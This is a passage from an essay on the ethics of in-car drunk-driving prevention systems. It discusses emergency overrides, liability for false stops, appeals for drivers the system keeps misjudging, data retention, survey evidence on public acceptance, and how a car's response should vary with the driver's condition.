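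How much the test intrudes depends partly on how long it takes. At the US average of about 890 trips a year:

One second per test = 15 minutes a year

One minute per test = 15 hours a year

Older interlocks could take a minute or more to warm up. In 2006 a Swedish government commission estimated that putting interlocks in every car would cost 14 billion kronor a year, about a third of it for the inconvenience. That was twice the roughly 7 billion kronor a year that drunk-driving crashes cost the country, including the human cost. Sweden's road administration thought the estimate took too little account of technical progress, and a fast passive sensor would indeed remove most of the inconvenience.

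Who learns the result also matters. If only the driver sees it, the test is more like a car checking its own brakes than like a police search. The objection is much stronger if the car reports a failed test to anyone else.

### Emergencies

Three people have each drunk slightly too much to drive legally. One is camping when a wildfire approaches. Another needs to get away from a violent partner. The third is at a remote farmhouse with someone who is having a stroke, and the ambulance is 40 minutes away. If a safety system prevents their cars from starting, someone may die as a result.

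Husak's figure gives a sense of the risks. Suppose that a five-mile drive normally carries a one in ten million risk of death, and that alcohol raises this risk as much as it raises the risk of a crash:

At 0.08: 4 × 1 in 10 million = 1 in 2.5 million

At 0.15: 12 × 1 in 10 million ≈ 1 in 830,000

Either risk is far smaller than the risk of staying in the path of a fire. The stroke case is less clear, because paramedics can begin treatment when they arrive, and a drunk, panicking driver may crash with the patient in the car.

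NHTSA has asked the public how often such emergencies would occur, whether cars should have an override and whether to cap the car's speed while the driver is using it. The agency also raises the possibility that a drunk person whose car won't start may be stranded in the cold, become a victim of crime or decide to walk home along the road.

The difficulty is that people would use an override without an emergency. *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability* suggests why. It links people's attitudes to overriding a speed limiter to beliefs about saving time and enjoying fast driving, as well as beliefs about controlling the car responsibly to reduce the risk of a crash. Carsten (2018) describes a London trial in which bus drivers could override a speed limiter only in an emergency, with mainly positive results. But bus drivers are at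 work and can expect their employer to ask questions, unlike someone leaving a party.

| Design | Where it falls short | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Override button with no restrictions | Does little to protect other road users | Pressing it whenever the car refuses to start |
| Low-speed mode, such as 40 km/h | Too slow to escape a fire or another car, and dangerous on a motorway | Driving home drunk at low speed every weekend |
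| One permitted trip a year | No help in a second emergency | Saving it for a night out |

A car limited to 40 km/h in low-speed mode would take more than 22 minutes to drive 15 kilometres away from a wildfire, compared with 10 minutes at 90 km/h. The mode would be more useful for moving a car off a level crossing or out of a flooding car park.

Allowing each driver one free trip a year would still limit abuse. Jewett and colleagues' estimates for 2012 work out at about 29 drunk trips a year for each adult who reported driving drunk, so one free trip would let through about 3 percent of them. The true share would be higher, because someone who drives drunk only once a year could use the free trip for it. The allowance would also help sober drivers. If specificity were 99.9 percent and errors were random, about 78 percent of drivers would have no more than one false stop a year, which the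 free trip would cover.

This seems the best of the three designs, perhaps with a speed limit of around 80 km/h and flashing hazard lights to discourage casual use. The car should offer a second test before allowing the trip, so that a sober driver doesn't waste it on a false alarm.

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest that a car with an emergency override could register and report its use, so that the threat of prosecution deters misuse. False alarms make this risky. Suppose that cars have an unrestricted button, and that every wrongly stopped sober driver presses it, along with 5 percent of the drunk drivers the system stops. Using the national figures for a system with 99.9 percent sensitivity and specificity:

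Sober users = 226.9 million

Drunk users = 126.9 million × 0.05 ≈ 6.3 million

Sober share = 226.9 ÷ (226.9 + 6.3) ≈ 97 percent

If cars reported every override to the police, nearly all the reports would be about sober drivers. A record of an override should therefore count against a driver only alongside better evidence, such as a police breath test.

### Who answers for a mistake

Carmakers can take on more responsibility without drivers having any less. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist distinguish blame for a past crash from responsibility for preventing future ones, and argue that both can exist at once. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the driver was drunk and speeding, and Ford let its automation run far above the speed limit.

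**A sober driver is stranded.** The driver has done nothing wrong, so the cost should fall on someone else. US product-liability law generally covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A broken sensor could count as a manufacturing defect. But a sensor that works as designed will also strand some people, who may struggle to prove that the design was defective, and few would sue over a missed shift. A fixed payment would be simpler. At $50 per false stop, and with every car equipped:

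Payments = 227 million × $50 ≈ $11 billion a year

That is more than three times the estimated $3.2 billion cost of putting sensors in a year's new cars. With a specificity of 99.99 percent, the payments would fall to about $1.1 billion, so carmakers would have a strong incentive to reduce false alarms.

If the sensor misses a drunk driver, the driver is still to blame, because the sensor did not make them drink or drive. The carmaker should be held responsible for a sensor that performs worse than its certified standard, but not for every miss, since any usable threshold lets some drunk drivers through. If carmakers had to pay for each missed drunk driver but not for stranding sober ones, they would set the threshold too low, and the opposite rule would encourage them to set it too high.

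**A driver takes the car starting as permission to drive.** Someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.07 hesitates outside a restaurant, then drives home because the car starts. NHTSA worries about this misunderstanding. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist think such misunderstandings are unlikely, because an interlock obviously measures only alcohol. They add that pilots have become complacent about devices that work throughout a flight, whereas an interlock works mainly before the journey.

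These points are less reassuring for a camera that monitors the whole trip, especially if the carmaker advertises it as detecting "impairment". Drivers might trust it to notice tiredness or the effects of a new medicine. Carmakers could reduce the danger by never having the car display a "pass" and by stating in the manual that the car may start even if the driver is unfit to drive. NHTSA's planned research on a dashboard signal for impaired drivers should also examine what people conclude when the signal stays off.

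### Errors that fall on the same people

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist argue that it is reasonable for everyone to share the burden of protecting people from the few who drive dangerously. This argument works for red lights and crash barriers, whose burdens are spread widely, but not for a camera that keeps misjudging someone with involuntary eye movements, because that person bears far more than a fair share. In the earlier example, in which all the errors affected 1 percent of drivers, each of them had 89 false stops a year.

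A person whose car won't start on one trip in ten may lose a job over it, and can't avoid the stops by behaving better. Even if 11,904 deaths a year matter more than repeated inconvenience to a minority, preventing them doesn't require leaving that person without a remedy.

Even warnings, the mildest response, may harm some people. NHTSA has asked whether multiple warnings could distract people with auditory or sensory processing disabilities.

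A driver needs an appeal that works on the spot. If the camera flags them, the car could accept a breath sample instead. For the driver with 89 false stops a year, and a breath sensor that wrongly flags one sober person in 1,000:

Remaining false stops = 89 × 0.001 = 0.089 a year, or about one every 11 years

This assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, which is plausible when the cause is an eye condition.

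The driver should also be able to have the fault corrected permanently. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist mention electronic driving licences that could signal to the car that a driver is exempt, for example because they cannot breathe normally. A complete exemption would let that person drive drunk, and the licence could reveal a medical condition to anyone able to read it. A better licence would specify an alternative test without giving the reason. If the carmaker disputes the fault, an independent examiner should decide, and the driver should not have to pay for a specialist's report to use their own car.

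### What the car needs to record

To decide whether to start, a car needs only the current reading. Retests, overrides and appeals require somewhat more.

| Purpose | Minimum record | When the car could delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to start | Current reading | Immediately |
| Set a waiting time before a retest | Time of the failed test | After the driver passes |
| Limit emergency trips | Date of the last one | When the allowance renews |
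| Support an appeal | Results of failed tests and retests | When the driver chooses, or after a few months |
| Investigate a crash | Last result and the car's response | At the next trip, if there was no crash |

None of these purposes requires a video of the driver's face or a map of where they went. An appeal does need a history, because a driver can't show a pattern of errors if the car has erased the records. The driver should control that history.

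Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist point out that an interlock doesn't have to log failed tests. They recognise that people may not want the government to know how often they tried to start a car after drinking, if the attempt is not a crime. They see less reason for privacy when a driver fails a test on the road, because drunk driving is an offence. But a false alarm can make a sober driver fail, so a failed test should not count as proof of drunk driving.

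Insurers could use a log of failed tests to raise premiums, and police might want to know whether a suspect's car had refused to start that evening. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist suggest that employers and health services could use the log to identify people in the early stages of alcoholism. Some people might get help sooner, but others could lose their jobs. If the sensor were 99.9 percent accurate, nearly two in three failed tests would be mistakes. People who fear the log would have another reason to disable the sensor.

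Processing the data inside the car avoids creating a company database that hackers could steal or insurers could buy. The EU already requires its drowsiness and distraction warnings to work this way, while the US law leaves privacy rules to NHTSA, which has asked whether to prohibit cameras from recording certain images. But someone with access to the car may be able to extract any data it stores, and only deleting the data prevents that. Neither on-board processing nor deletion can hide the result from a passenger who sees that the car won't start, or from an employer who sees that a van hasn't left the depot.

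### What the public would accept

In a Johns Hopkins University survey that NHTSA cites, 63.4 percent of respondents supported Congress's decision to "require drunk driving prevention in all new vehicles". Slightly more, 64.9 percent, agreed that all new cars should have an automatic sensor to prevent anyone over the legal alcohol limit from driving. NHTSA describes the study as relatively small. Both statements were worded as if the technology worked, with no mention of false alarms or cost, so the responses measure support for the goal better than support for any existing system.

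Patibandla and Greer (2025), in *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment*, asked more detailed questions. They surveyed 115 people in the United States, recruited through flyers at research labs and local networks. About 89 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample does not represent US drivers. The table shows how comfortable respondents said they would be with each system, on a scale from 1 to 5.

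| System in the question | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Breath alcohol monitoring that "locks the ignition of your car" | 3.72 |
| Passive breath alcohol monitoring throughout the drive | 3.66 |
| Monitoring of eye movements | 3.24 |
| Tracking of posture and hand placement | 3.17 |

On average, respondents were more comfortable with a device that could lock the ignition than with a camera that tracked their eyes, which does not fit Patibandla and Greer's conclusion that people prefer less intrusive systems such as eye tracking. Respondents may have been more comfortable with the alcohol test because it has an obvious purpose and, if it works, affects only people who have been drinking. Average trust in the accuracy of monitoring was only 3.03.

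The researchers also asked what rate of false positives, in which the system "mistakenly predicts the driver is under the influence of alcohol", people would be comfortable with. About 30 percent of respondents chose a rate of 10 percent, and 24 percent chose zero. At one check per trip, a 10 percent rate would give the average US driver 89 false alarms a year. Few people would tolerate that if each false alarm kept the car from starting, so respondents may have been thinking of warnings or may not have worked out what the percentage meant. A better question would ask how many times a year they would accept being stopped while sober.

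Respondents were slightly more likely to want a drunk driver's car to involve the authorities if the car was someone else's. This option made up 13.6 percent of answers about other people's cars and 9.0 percent of answers about the respondent's own. Having the car pull over was about twice as popular as involving the authorities for other people's cars, and three times as popular for the respondent's own. Privacy also mattered to respondents, with 62 percent preferring local processing and only 9 percent preferring the cloud.

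Public support has legal weight, because NHTSA has to consider consumer acceptance when deciding whether a standard is practicable. But public support doesn't make a system fair to the minority of drivers it misjudges. The agency distinguishes legitimate concerns from letters by people who believe they have a right to drive drunk.

### Matching the response to the impairment

The arguments support different responses depending on the driver's condition and whether the car is already moving.

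| Driver's condition | Best-supported response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk, before the trip | Refuse to start, with a second test and a limited emergency trip | Protects others at a small cost if the reading is wrong |
| Drunk but awake, on the road | Warn, brake earlier and limit speed gradually | A sudden stop could endanger other people |
| Affected by other drugs | Warn and brake earlier | Sensors can't reliably separate dangerous drug use from illness or treatment |
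| Drowsy | Warn, suggest a rest and brake earlier | Rest can solve the problem, and the signs are ambiguous |
| Distracted | Warn and brake earlier | The driver can look up at once |
| Unresponsive | Make a controlled stop and call for help | The driver is making no decision for the car to overrule |

A car is justified in refusing to start only if its sensor is far more accurate than today's cameras. Stopping the car when the driver is unresponsive is the easiest case to justify ethically, because almost anyone would want the car to take over if they fainted, and a driver who is awake can cancel the stop.

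The hardest case is a drunk driver who is awake and already on the road. The harm-to-others argument supports intervening, but stopping the car in its lane would also put the people in the cars behind at risk without their consent. Slowing the car gradually and guiding the driver to a safe place to stop would address both concerns, although a determined driver may keep going.

If the danger to others justifies overruling a drunk driver, it could also justify a strong response to a drowsy one, because someone who has been awake for 19 hours may drive at least as badly as someone with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%. But drowsiness has no equivalent of a breath test or a legal limit, and a car that refused to start for tired drivers would repeatedly strand nurses and other night workers who had no other way home.
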